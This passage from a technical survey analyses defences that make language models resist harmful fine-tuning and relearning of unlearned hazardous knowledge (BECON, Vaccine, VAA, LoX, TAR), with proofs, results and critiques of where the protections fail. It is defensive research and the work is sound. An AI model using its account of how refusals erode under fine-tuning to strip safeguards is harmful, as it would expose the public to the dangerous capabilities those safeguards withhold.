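Applying the one-step lower bound repeatedly gives a bound for t steps. Its first term is (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗΔ₀, and the squared gradient at each step is subtracted from it, with less weight on earlier steps. This sum includes the gradient at the starting point, but the printed theorem and the last line of its proof leave it out. The omission must be a slip, since the printed version would guarantee a loss of at least 498.5 after one step from the steep start, when the true loss is zero.

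A loss can never be below its minimum, so a negative lower bound is uninformative. When κ is large and η = 1/σ_max, the one-step bound is positive only if ‖gₜ‖² is less than about σ_maxΔₜ, half the largest value that the earlier inequality allows. Even in a favourable case, the shallow start, the accumulated bound turns negative after about 405 steps, when the true loss is still 222 and the attacker has most of the 2,300 steps left.

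The proof assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction everywhere, and that the attacker computes each gradient on the full dataset. Neither is true of language models in practice, and Nguyen and colleagues leave random batches to future work. Their simulated attackers also used AdamW, a version of Adam, rather than plain gradient descent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sophia* that Adam takes steps of about the same size in steep and shallow directions, so the condition number affects it differently. They also prove that a simplified version of Sophia, one of the optimisers tried against SpecDef, has a running-time bound for convex losses that does not depend on the condition number.

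Another gap is that the lower bound requires small gradients at every step of the attack, but BECON reduces them only near the released weights. Sarker and colleagues target the whole attack path more directly, with a method meant to make each harmful update smaller than the last.

### The objective

BECON's full objective is

minimise L_align(θ) + λ₁L_plateau(θ) + λ₂ minₖ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ maxₖ‖gₖ‖²

L_align is the prediction loss on refusals. For the last two terms, BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, and gₖ is now the average gradient of group k. The main experiments used batches of 16 examples, split into four groups of four, and set λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = λ₃ = 0.1.

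The plateau term is nearly the same as Booster's penalty, with a simulated step of length 0.1. Booster counts all harmful examples equally, while BECON gives more weight to those whose loss changes most. If dᵢ is the fall for example i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(|dᵢ|/τ) / Σⱼ exp(|dⱼ|/τ)

with τ = 0.5. Two examples with falls of 0.1 and 0.6 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the penalty is 0.47 instead of the plain average of 0.35. Smaller falls produce nearly equal weights, and the weighting made little difference in practice. With the plateau term alone, Llama-2-7B's harmful scores on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K were 13.1%, 15.9% and 8.9%, compared with 14.3%, 15.9% and 9.1% for Booster.

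### Estimating curvature from gradients

The two remaining terms are proxies for the smallest and largest singular values of the harmful Hessian. BECON derives them from the Gauss–Newton matrix, the first-derivative part of the Hessian that SpecDef's proof neglected. BECON omits the part that comes from the outputs' second derivatives.

For the usual prediction loss ℓ, the Gauss–Newton matrix has a convenient form. Sample an answer ŷ from the model's own predictions, compute the gradient as if ŷ were correct, and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. Averaged over many samples, this gives the matrix exactly:

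H_GN = E[∇ℓ(ŷ) ∇ℓ(ŷ)ᵀ]

Liu and colleagues used this identity to speed up training. Nguyen and colleagues use it to build an estimate from the groups. Gradients for sampled answers average to zero, so the products of gradients from different examples cancel on average, and group gradients can replace individual ones. With B examples in groups of M, the estimate is

Ĥ = (M²/B) Σₖ gₖgₖᵀ

The largest singular value of Ĥ is at least (M²/B) times the largest ‖gₖ‖². If the group gradients are linearly independent, the smallest non-zero singular value is at most (M²/B) times the smallest ‖gₖ‖². BECON can therefore push up the condition number of Ĥ by raising the largest group gradient norm and lowering the smallest, without computing any singular values.

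Training on these terms requires the gradient of ‖g‖², which is 2Hg, where H is the Hessian of the group's loss. BECON approximates it with a finite difference:

∇‖g‖² ≈ (2/ε)[∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ − εg)]

For example, let L = 2x², which has a curvature of 4. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 2, and with ε = 0.1 the displaced point is 0.3, where the gradient is 1.2. The formula gives (2/0.1)(2 − 1.2) = 16. This is exact, since ‖g‖² = 16x² has slope 32x, which is 16 at x = 0.5.

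The approximation is exact only for quadratics. For other losses, Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* that it averages the curvature along the step from θ to the displaced point. BECON's step has length ε‖g‖, so it averages over a longer stretch when the group gradient is large. The approximation is faster than exact differentiation. Karakida and colleagues estimate that training with a gradient penalty takes about six matrix multiplications per layer instead of nine, and on image networks it was more than twice as fast. BECON needs the calculation only for the two groups with the largest and smallest gradients.

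### Do the stand-ins track the true condition number?

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would capture very little of the Hessian. With four groups, Ĥ has at most four non-zero singular values, while the model has millions of trainable weights, so the smallest of the four gives almost no information about the shallowest direction of the full Hessian. The stand-ins also do not account for the angles between gradients. If two group gradients have length 1 and are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, the condition number of the corresponding matrix is 199, but the ratio of the stand-ins is 1.

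A larger problem is that BECON's implementation computes the gradients with the harmful answers from the training data instead of answers sampled from the model. This is simpler and takes less compute, but it produces an "empirical Fisher" matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this matrix does not generally capture curvature. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) also distinguishes it from the Gauss–Newton matrix.

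Curvature and the squared gradient used to approximate it can differ widely, even in a model with a single weight θ. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and the loss is −log p. The curvature is p(1 − p), which equals the average squared gradient over answers sampled from the model. The squared gradient for the actual harmful answer is (1 − p)². The curvature is 0.0099 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, but the squared gradient falls from 0.98 to 0.0001. When computed on real answers, the squared gradient therefore mostly reflects how badly the model predicts the harmful answer.

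Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the two estimates differ in general, and they also ran BECON with sampled answers. On Llama-2-7B, this changed harmful scores by at most 1.7 percentage points and task accuracy by at most 1.1, so the choice of labels hardly affects the outcome. But similar harmful scores don't show that either version measures curvature well, because both include the plateau term and their protection may come from something other than conditioning.

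Nguyen and colleagues made the only direct measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model than those in the main tests. They computed the singular values for one LoRA module in the last block during BECON's training. The smallest fell, the largest rose and the condition number increased, as intended. This is encouraging, but it covers a tiny part of one model, and they did not measure whether the change survived an attack.

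### Does raising the largest gradient undo the plateau?

BECON's curvature and gradient terms do not directly conflict when curvature is measured with gradients for sampled answers. Those gradients can be large while the gradient for the actual harmful answers is small, as in the valley described at the start of this section, which has steep walls and a gentle floor.

With real answers, the plateau term penalises the harmful gradient and the last term rewards part of it. Suppose one of the four groups has a gradient of length m and the others have none. The average gradient has length m/4, so with equal weights the plateau term adds about 5 × 0.1 × m/4 = 0.125m to the objective, while the last term subtracts 0.1m². Once m passes 0.625, increasing that group's gradient lowers the total. If all the plateau term's weight were on that group, the threshold would be 2.5. Beyond that point, only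 the alignment loss limits the gradient.

The terms can still coexist, because the plateau term depends mainly on the average gradient and the others depend on the gradients of individual groups. If two groups have gradients of 10 and −10 along the same direction, the average is zero and the largest squared norm is 100. Kunstner and colleagues show more generally that the average product of each gradient with itself equals the gradients' covariance plus the product of the average gradient with itself. BECON can therefore flatten the average harmful loss while making the gradients of harmful examples point in different directions. These conflicting gradients might themselves slow an attacker who trains on small mixed batches. They would help less if all the harmful data resembled one group with a large gradient, and the experiments did not include attacks restricted to one category of harm.

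### Results in a fine-tuning service

Nguyen and colleagues used the same non-overlapping datasets as for Antibody. In the main test, each customer's dataset had 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and fine-tuning made 20 passes through it. The table gives harmful scores after fine-tuning. "Conditioning only" means BECON without the plateau term.

| Model and task | Ordinary alignment | Booster | Conditioning only | Full BECON |
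|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST2 | 36.29% | 14.31% | 12.49% | 11.16% |
| Llama-2-7B, AGNEWS | 34.57% | 15.88% | 13.59% | 13.59% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.94% | 9.06% | 20.13% | 3.72% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SST2 | 40.77% | 28.47% | 19.98% | 16.21% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AGNEWS | 39.91% | 19.22% | 14.21% | 4.24% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.05% | 22.13% | 8.72% | 8.15% |
| Qwen-2-7B, SST2 | 33.86% | 3.96% | 7.29% | 3.34% |
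| Qwen-2-7B, AGNEWS | 31.00% | 3.48% | 7.10% | 2.91% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.54% | 2.19% | 3.62% | 2.48% |
| Qwen-3-4B, SST2 | 17.45% | 3.96% | 6.01% | 2.67% |
| Qwen-3-4B, AGNEWS | 15.35% | 2.10% | 3.96% | 1.33% |
| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 7.77% | 6.91% | 3.05% | 4.77% |

BECON had a lower harmful score than Booster in eleven of the twelve tests, though often by only a point or two. Its task accuracy was never more than 1.3 points below Booster's. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, BECON had an advantage over Booster only when at least 10% of the data was harmful, and the gap widened as that share increased. With 25% harmful data, the harmful scores were 7.1% for BECON and 13.5% for Booster.

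BECON also protected against harmful examples from a different source. When the attack used PureBad-100, a set of 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' experiments, BECON reduced Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 11.3–15.8% to 2.5–3.0% across the three tasks. This test did not include Booster.

Nguyen and colleagues' full Antibody method did even better than BECON, keeping Llama-2-7B's harmful scores at or below 1.5% on these tasks, but it also reweights examples during the customer's fine-tuning run. Its alignment stage alone gave a harmful score of 10.9% on GSM8K, so BECON is stronger when the defender can act only before fine-tuning.

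### What each term contributes

In the main ablation, which used GSM8K and Llama-2-7B, the two terms worked much better together than apart, as the theory predicts. The harmful score was 20.13% with conditioning alone, 10.40% with the plateau term alone and 3.72% with both. The plateau figure is a little uncertain because an appendix gives 8.92% for what appears to be the same test.

The other tests gave different results. With Llama-2-7B, conditioning alone achieved about 95% of BECON's reduction on SST2 and all of it on AGNEWS, and with Qwen-3-4B it beat the full method on GSM8K. Conditioning alone scored lower than Booster in six of the twelve tests. Random variation does not explain these results, because repeated runs with three seeds on Qwen-2-7B had standard deviations of at most 1.5 points, while the reductions were 11 to 27 points.

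These results show that the conditioning terms protect the model, but not that they do so by changing the condition number. One of the two terms lowers the smallest group gradient, so it is itself a gradient penalty. Because training shuffles examples between groups, this term can act on many examples over time. Nguyen and colleagues always switched the two terms on or off together, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of penalising gradients from the effect of changing the condition number.

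A comparison with an adapted version of Zheng and colleagues' method supports a new approach to conditioning. On Llama-2-7B, the older method gave harmful scores of 38.6% on SST2, 38.0% on AGNEWS and 27.8% on GSM8K, all higher than those from ordinary alignment. It conditions the features that a linear classifier would use, which evidently does little to slow fine-tuning of the language model.

### Relearning after unlearning

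Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON's penalties to negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method that trains a model to treat unwanted text as an answer to avoid. They used the combination to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, then fine-tuned the model on samples of the removed material. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gets about 25%.

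| | Unlearning alone | Unlearning with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 passes through the relearning data | 51% | 26% |
| After relearning from 60 examples | 63% | 36% |

BECON almost completely prevented relearning in the first test and substantially reduced it in the second. Both attacks were small, however. The SpecDef experiments used 1,020 questions for relearning. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how much general ability the unlearned model kept after they added BECON's terms, so part of the resistance could come from wider damage to the model.

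### Open-weight attacks

To simulate an attacker who has the model's weights, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on purely harmful data and varied the number of passes through it. They compared BECON with RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster and TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Passes through the data | Harmful score: BECON | Booster | Vaccine | RepNoise | TAR |
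|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00% | 1.43% | 1.57% | 13.02% | 42.63% |
| 10 | 3.43% | 2.58% | 8.30% | 16.31% | 50.64% |
| 20 | 27.47% | 24.32% | 30.04% | 15.74% | 54.51% |
| 50 | 50.21% | 48.78% | 55.08% | 43.35% | 55.08% |
| 75 | 50.50% | 49.21% | 56.94% | 53.51% | 55.79% |
| 100 | 52.50% | 51.93% | 59.37% | 55.79% | 54.94% |

BECON resisted harmful fine-tuning almost completely for five passes through the data. After 20 passes, more than a quarter of its answers were harmful, a result close to those of TAR and RepNoise. Higher learning rates also weakened it, raising its harmful score from about 1% to 54.5% over the range tested. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* had objected that conditioning penalties do not guarantee lasting protection, and these results support that objection. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not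 prevent it.

Booster is the most informative comparison for BECON's design. Booster had a lower harmful score than BECON at every training length except five passes, by up to 3.2 points, although BECON was slightly better at five of the six learning rates. The conditioning terms, which helped in the fine-tuning service, added no clear protection here.

RepNoise's apparent lead at 20 passes came from a lucky run. Most of the open-weight results use a single random seed, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated this setting with three. RepNoise averaged 32.3% with a standard deviation of 14.8 points, and BECON averaged 25.6% with a standard deviation of 1.7.

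The paper suggests that the scores are similar under the strongest attacks because current open-weight defences share a limit, and it cites the limit theorems. Those theorems concern inflated weight matrices, but the paper doesn't measure whether BECON inflates any. The ceiling of 50% to 60% may be the harmful score of a fully compromised Llama-2-7B on this benchmark. The table doesn't include an undefended model to check this against.

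BECON's own training uses LoRA, but it merges the added weights into the model before release, so an attacker cannot just remove them. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked the protected model by fine-tuning all its weights on 100 harmful examples. The harmful score stayed below 6% at every setting they tried. These runs lasted at most five passes over the data, about as long as BECON resisted LoRA attacks, and again included no undefended model for comparison. The results show that the protection isn't specific to LoRA attacks, but they give little evidence about longer training.

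### Losses in ability and computing cost

Nguyen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B before and after immunisation. The first four rows show general ability, and the last three show accuracy after harmless fine-tuning.

| Test | Before immunisation | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 38.9% | 42.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3% | 71.7% |
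| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| Fine-tuned on SST2 | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Fine-tuned on AGNEWS | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | 18.2% | 16.0% |

BECON's clearest downsides are the drops of about four points on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The lower GSM8K score probably comes from alignment training in general, since an ordinarily aligned model reached only 12.2% after fine-tuning on the same clean data. BECON improved trainability compared with that model.

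Immunising Llama-2-7B with BECON took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as with TAR (2.7 hours) or RepNoise (2.6 hours). BECON's peak memory use was lower, at 60 gigabytes compared with 78 for TAR and 87 for RepNoise, because it keeps one copy of the model and reuses stored gradients to restore the weights after each simulated step. The developer immunises the model only once, before release.

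## Training for safety that survives small weight changes

Booster, Antibody and BECON all reshape the harmful loss so that harmful training has less effect. A developer can instead leave the harmful loss unchanged and train the model's refusals to survive later changes to its weights. During the alignment stage, methods of this kind search for the small weight change that most weakens the model's refusals, then train the model to refuse even with that change in place.

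### The worst small change

Zloczower and colleagues reduce several of these methods to one formula:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

Here L_align is the alignment loss, L_c is the capability loss, δ is the simulated change, and ρ is the upper limit on the length of δ. The maximum applies only to the alignment loss.

Suppose one setting of the weights has an alignment loss of 0 but lies in a narrow valley with a curvature of 100. Another has a loss of 0.02 and lies in a wide valley with a curvature of 1. The first is better under the ordinary training objective. But a weight change of length 0.1 raises the first loss to ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 and the second only to 0.025, so the second is better under the min-max objective.

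Finding the worst change exactly would take too long at every training step. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that researchers first developed to help models generalise to new data, approximates it with one step uphill:

1. Compute the gradient g of the alignment loss at θ.
2. Move a distance ρ in that direction, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss at this new point.
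4. Return to θ and update the weights with the gradient from step 3.

To first order, this minimises L_align(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so it penalises the length of the alignment gradient. Booster's penalty has almost the same form but applies to the harmful gradient. Flattening the alignment loss need not flatten the harmful loss, so after sharpness-aware training an attacker's first steps may still lower the harmful loss as fast as before. Sharpness-aware training is meant to let the weights move further before refusals fail. This could also help when a customer's data is harmless, since training on that data also moves the weights.

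### Vaccine and T-Vaccine

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) applies the idea to a model's activations instead of its weights. Huang and colleagues first compared the outputs of the attention layers on refusal examples before and after a customer's fine-tuning. The outputs drifted further when more of the customer's data was harmful. During one run, the drift began to grow at about the same time as the alignment loss. They infer that the drift breaks the refusals, although the timing alone can't establish this.

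A shift in activations can stand in for a change in weights. If fine-tuning changes a linear layer's matrix from W to W + ΔW, its output for input x changes by ΔWx. Vaccine adds such a shift directly. It computes the gradient g_l of the alignment loss with respect to the output of each layer l, and shifts that output by

ε_l = ρg_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

The limit ρ applies to the combined length of the shifts across all L layers. For example, if two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 4, their shifts have lengths 0.6ρ and 0.8ρ. A second pass through the model, with the shifts in place, computes the weight update. Vaccine can choose a different shift for every example, whereas a single real weight change has to produce the shifts for all examples, so the simulated damage is more flexible than real damage in this respect.

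In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 SST2 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary alignment, and task accuracy fell by less than a point. Both scores are high partly because alignment worked poorly in this setup. Even when none of the examples were harmful, the score was 42.4% with Vaccine and 48.6% with ordinary alignment.

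The direction of the shift affects both safety and accuracy. At one setting, shifts along the gradient gave a harmful score of 49.0% and a task accuracy of 93.6%. Random shifts gave a harmful score of 56.0%, no better than ordinary alignment, and an accuracy of 73.8%. As the shift size ρ rose from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 89.0%. Each training step took about twice as long as in ordinary alignment.

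Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that shifting every layer was counterproductive. In a 32-layer model, shifting about the first 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6%, compared with 23.8% for all 32. The last ten layers also had small harmful gradients. Their method, T-Vaccine, therefore picks a few layers at each step, usually eight, and shifts and trains only those. The probability of picking a layer is proportional to the size of its harmful gradient. T-Vaccine needs some harmful examples (200 in the tests), which Vaccine does not.

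The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7B from Liu and colleagues' tests, which used different alignment data from the original Vaccine experiments.

| Customer's data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, 10% harmful | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| SST2, 40% harmful | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |
| AGNEWS, 10% harmful | 34.1% | 27.5% | 9.6% |
| GSM8K, 10% harmful | 69.7% | 34.3% | 18.0% |

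T-Vaccine had the lowest score in every row, but the choice of layers may not explain all of its advantage. The shifted layers share one length limit, so each can shift further when there are fewer of them. T-Vaccine also freezes the remaining layers, which could separately affect the result. Freezing them reduced peak memory from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, so the method fits on a consumer graphics card. With 10% harmful data, both methods had an average accuracy on the three tasks about three points lower than ordinary alignment.

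A shift protects only the behaviour measured by the loss that sets its direction. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that attacks succeeded 99% of the time when Vaccine's shifts followed the loss on a harmless medical task, compared with 14% after undefended fine-tuning. The experiment appears to use Vaccine during the customer's fine-tuning run, but Huang and colleagues designed it for the alignment stage, so the result is weak evidence against the original method. It still shows that resistance to shifts based on one loss may not protect refusals at all.

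### Refusals that are easily forgotten

Some refusals can be much more fragile than others, which an average alignment loss doesn't show. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tracked individual refusals during fine-tuning and found that many of the same ones failed across different tasks and shares of harmful data. The alignment loss on these examples was also more sensitive to weight changes.

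Their method, VAA, first fine-tunes an aligned model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data. Refusals that fail at any point during this trial run form a vulnerable group, and the others form a second group. VAA then repeats the alignment stage with the objective

fᵢ(θ) = (1 − λ)ℓᵢ(θ) + λℓᵢ(θ + εᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on group i and εᵢ is a sharpness-aware step uphill on that loss. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under changed weights.

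At each step, a sampler picks one group to train on, choosing group i with probability qᵢ. It then multiplies qᵢ by exp(ηfᵢ/qᵢ), where fᵢ is the group's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Groups with high losses therefore get more training. Dividing by qᵢ compensates for rarely picked groups being updated less often.

Chen and colleagues tested VAA on a Llama model with seven billion weights, fine-tuning all of them on customer data that was 10% harmful. Averaged over SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, the harmful score was 24.8% with VAA, 31.3% with Vaccine and 34.5% with ordinary alignment. VAA and ordinary alignment had about the same average task accuracy. On harmless SST2 data, VAA reduced the harmful score from 23.1% to 12.4%, which supports the idea that stable refusals also help against accidental damage.

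The groups account for about half of VAA's benefit. On SST2 with 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.9% for ordinary alignment, 26.4% for VAA without groups and 20.0% for the full method. Training on the vulnerable group alone gave 29.3%, so the other refusals need training too. Groups from a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where VAA reduced the score from 33.1% to 22.1%. This suggests that some requests are hard for models from different families to refuse reliably. VAA needs about 1.5 times as much backpropagation as ordinary alignment, plus the trial run.

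### Extending the alignment update

*LoX* (2025) tries to get a similar result without further training. Let W_base be a weight matrix before alignment and ΔW_align the change that alignment made to it. The new matrix is

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αProj_k(ΔW_align)

where Proj_k keeps only the k directions in which alignment changed the matrix most. The developer sets k to the smallest number of directions that is enough to reproduce the aligned model's resistance to attack prompts. If ΔW_align = diag(3, 1, 0.5), k = 1 and α = 0.5, the total change becomes diag(4.5, 1, 0.5).

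LoX moves the model further along the directions that seem responsible for its safety, so later training has to undo a larger change. If fine-tuning reduced the first entry of the example by 2, that entry would fall from 3 to 1 in the original model and from 4.5 to 2.5 in the extended model. The formula does not limit how much further an attacker can train.

The method also depends on separating safety from other abilities. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this separation in five Llama and Qwen models. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour in general, and requests with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. Alignment may still have a few main directions, as LoX requires, but extending them could change much more than refusals.

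### Making unlearned knowledge stay lost

Relearning is a similar problem to the loss of refusals. In a test by Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, negative preference optimisation made Zephyr-7B lose hazardous biological knowledge, but one pass through as few as 20 to 60 of the removed examples brought harmful answers back. They therefore applied sharpness-aware minimisation to the forget loss ℓ_f, which is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted text:

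minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λℓ_r(θ)

The retain loss ℓ_r keeps other abilities intact. Besides sharpness-aware minimisation, Fan and colleagues tried four other ways of smoothing the loss: a direct gradient penalty, a curvature penalty, random noise and averaging weights over training. All five consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. Smoothing also helped against prompts designed to extract the removed knowledge.

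Their explanation is less well supported than this result. They argue that training drives the curvature along the gradient towards zero, but at a stationary point the penalty's gradient only has to cancel the gradients of the other terms, so the curvature need not be near zero. They also assume that the relearning attack exactly reverses unlearning, so that flattening the forget loss also flattens the attacker's loss.

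An attacker would more likely minimise the ordinary prediction loss, which can remain steep. In negative preference optimisation, the gradient of the forget loss is the gradient of the text's log-probability multiplied by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant. With β = 0.1 and r = 10⁻²⁰, this factor is about 0.02, so the forget loss is fifty times flatter than the loss the attacker follows. Such a small r requires only a modest change: for a text of 200 tokens, the average loss per token has to rise by 0.23.

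Another possible defence is to move the weights far from their original values. *From Dormant to Deleted* by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), which the survey *SoK* (2026) cites, regularises the weights to make unlearning resistant to tampering. If relearning has to cover a distance D and each step has length at most s, it needs at least D/s steps. But a large distance from the original weights doesn't guarantee a large D, because relearning can end at any weights that restore the knowledge, some of which may be much closer. For a similar reason, Rosati and colleagues doubted that distance could protect refusals.

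Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure resistance by summing the model's excess loss on the forgotten data over a relearning run. They call this sum the relearning delay and prove that, for convex losses and gradient descent, it is at most the condition number times the initial excess loss. Their method therefore tries to raise both factors. Each step trains on the retained data, increases the loss on the forgotten data, shrinks the weights slightly, and adds a little random noise to them. The noise is meant to reverse the drop in the condition number that they assume training causes.

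As with the condition-number regulariser, a high upper bound does not guarantee a long delay. The total can also be high even when relearning is fast. A loss that starts at 10 and halves at every step adds up to 20, as does one that starts at 1 and falls by 5% per step, but the first drops below 0.5 in five steps and the second takes 14.

Tran and Woo's method worked better on image classifiers than on image generators. When they made a ResNet50 classifier unlearn a random 30% of its training images, the version with noise matched a model retrained without those images more closely than four earlier methods did. Its average gap from the retrained model in accuracy and privacy measures was 0.024, compared with 0.050 for the best of the four. It also had a high relearning delay.

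When Tran and Woo tested the method on Stable Diffusion, from which they removed nudity, it shortened the delay before relearning. Adding noise and loss maximisation to ESD, an existing unlearning method, reduced the delay from 538 to 517, and adding them to SalUn, another such method, reduced it from 530 to 507. The models with these additions produced less nudity before relearning. Tran and Woo attribute the shorter delay to the Adam optimiser, which their theory does not cover.

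### The geometry of fragile safety

The fourth-power result of Springer and colleagues offers an explanation for why refusals need this kind of protection. Let F be the Fisher information matrix, which for a perfectly aligned model equals the Hessian of the alignment loss, and let P select its d most sensitive directions. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the customer's loss at the start of fine-tuning. The theorem has three main conditions:

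- F has a curvature of at least λ along each of the d directions, and almost none elsewhere.
- The component of g along the sensitive directions has length at most ε, a small number.
- The curvature of the customer's loss bends the path towards them: ‖F^½PHg‖ is at least γ.

With very small steps, the weights after training time t have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second has a significant one. The movement along them, scaled by F^½, is therefore at least ½γt² − εt, apart from terms of order t³. The damage is half the square of this movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8 if ε is negligible.

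The effect appears in a model with two weights, x and y. Let the alignment loss be 50y² and the customer's loss −x + xy, and start at x = y = 0. The customer's gradient initially points only along x, but as x grows, the gradient also pushes y away from zero. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −½t². The alignment loss is then about 12.5t⁴, which is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2.

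By the same formula, reducing the curvature of the alignment loss a hundredfold, from 50y² to 0.5y², reduces the damage at any given time a hundredfold. But because damage grows with the fourth power of time, the customer has to train only 3.2 times as long to do the original amount of damage. If the customer's gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, as it probably does with harmful data, damage grows with the square of time, and the customer has to train ten times as long.

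The guarantee holds only for a narrow range of t. Before t reaches about 2ε/γ, the term −εt can cancel the growth, and later the neglected terms can dominate. Springer and colleagues claim fourth-power growth for the whole early period, but this is justified only if ε is zero.

Their experiments test parts of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated in each layer. Some of this concentration may come from the method, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions they used. They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and measured how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, harmful data and bad medical or financial advice produced more overlap than ordinary harmless data. Training on a set of Alpaca examples chosen for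 their similarity to harmful data raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but the overlap did not stand out.

With LoRA, overlap was not clearly correlated with harmfulness. LoRA training on harmless dialogue summaries or school mathematics left the Llama model's harmfulness at 1.10, marginally below its starting level, although Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment unavoidable. They did not compute the coupling γ, which they consider too computationally demanding, and the main experiments do not track damage over time. The results therefore support a link between sensitive directions and lost safety, but not the fourth-power law.

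*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives more direct evidence about curvature, from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights. The experiments fine-tuned the model on a narrow set of data, then resumed training on pre-training data and measured how each step changed the loss on the narrow data. If g_n and H_n are the gradient and Hessian of that loss, and g_p is the pre-training gradient, one step with learning rate η changes it by about

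−ηg_n·g_p + ½η²g_pᵀH_ng_p

The second term can raise the loss even when the two gradients do not conflict. It mattered more when narrow data made up a larger share of the original fine-tuning, which fits the known benefit of mixing in pre-training data.

This supports flattening the loss on the behaviour a developer wants to keep. However, it does not test Springer and colleagues' mechanism, in which the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path. That bending remains even when the steps are very small, whereas the second term above shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The Pythia experiments also concern fine-tuned behaviour in general, not refusals.

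### Outside the protected neighbourhood

The min-max objective depends only on the loss within a distance ρ of the released weights. Its value is the same whether the loss beyond ρ stays flat or rises sharply, so a good result within that distance guarantees nothing about larger weight changes.

How soon an attacker can move the weights beyond the protected radius ρ depends on the harmful gradient, which these methods don't restrict. If that gradient has length at most G, plain gradient descent with learning rate η needs at least ρ/(ηG) steps. With ρ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and G = 1, the refusals are safe for 100 steps. Adam can move the weights that far much sooner. At the learning rate of 0.00003 used in Chen and colleagues' tests, a step that changes each of seven billion weights by that amount has a length of about 2.5, or 25 times the radius in this example.

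In practice, some protection lasts longer, because a loss that is flat nearby is often fairly flat further away. On SST2, VAA's harmful score was 14.6% after one pass through the data and 20.0% after five (about 625 steps), compared with 27.7% and 32.9% for ordinary alignment. Vaccine's protection faded more clearly as training grew longer. When 5% of the data was harmful, its harmful score rose from 41.4% with 500 examples to 55.4% with 2,500. Ordinary alignment reached about that level with 1,500. How long protection lasts depends on the shape of the loss in the particular model, so developers can only find out by testing.

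A developer can choose a larger ρ, but this can reduce accuracy, as it did for Vaccine at high settings. A single uphill step also approximates the worst change less accurately as the distance grows. With an open-weight model, the attacker can respond to a larger ρ by training for longer.

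## Penalties based on simulated attacks and linked capability loss

Longer fine-tuning can defeat a penalty that covers only weights close to the released ones. A developer can respond by simulating many steps of harmful fine-tuning during alignment and penalising the result. Another response, which Zloczower and colleagues call self-destruction, makes the model lose general ability as the attack progresses.

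### The inner and outer loops of TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the two nested loops of MLAC, Henderson and colleagues' early method, to large language models. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. Each outer step then works as follows:

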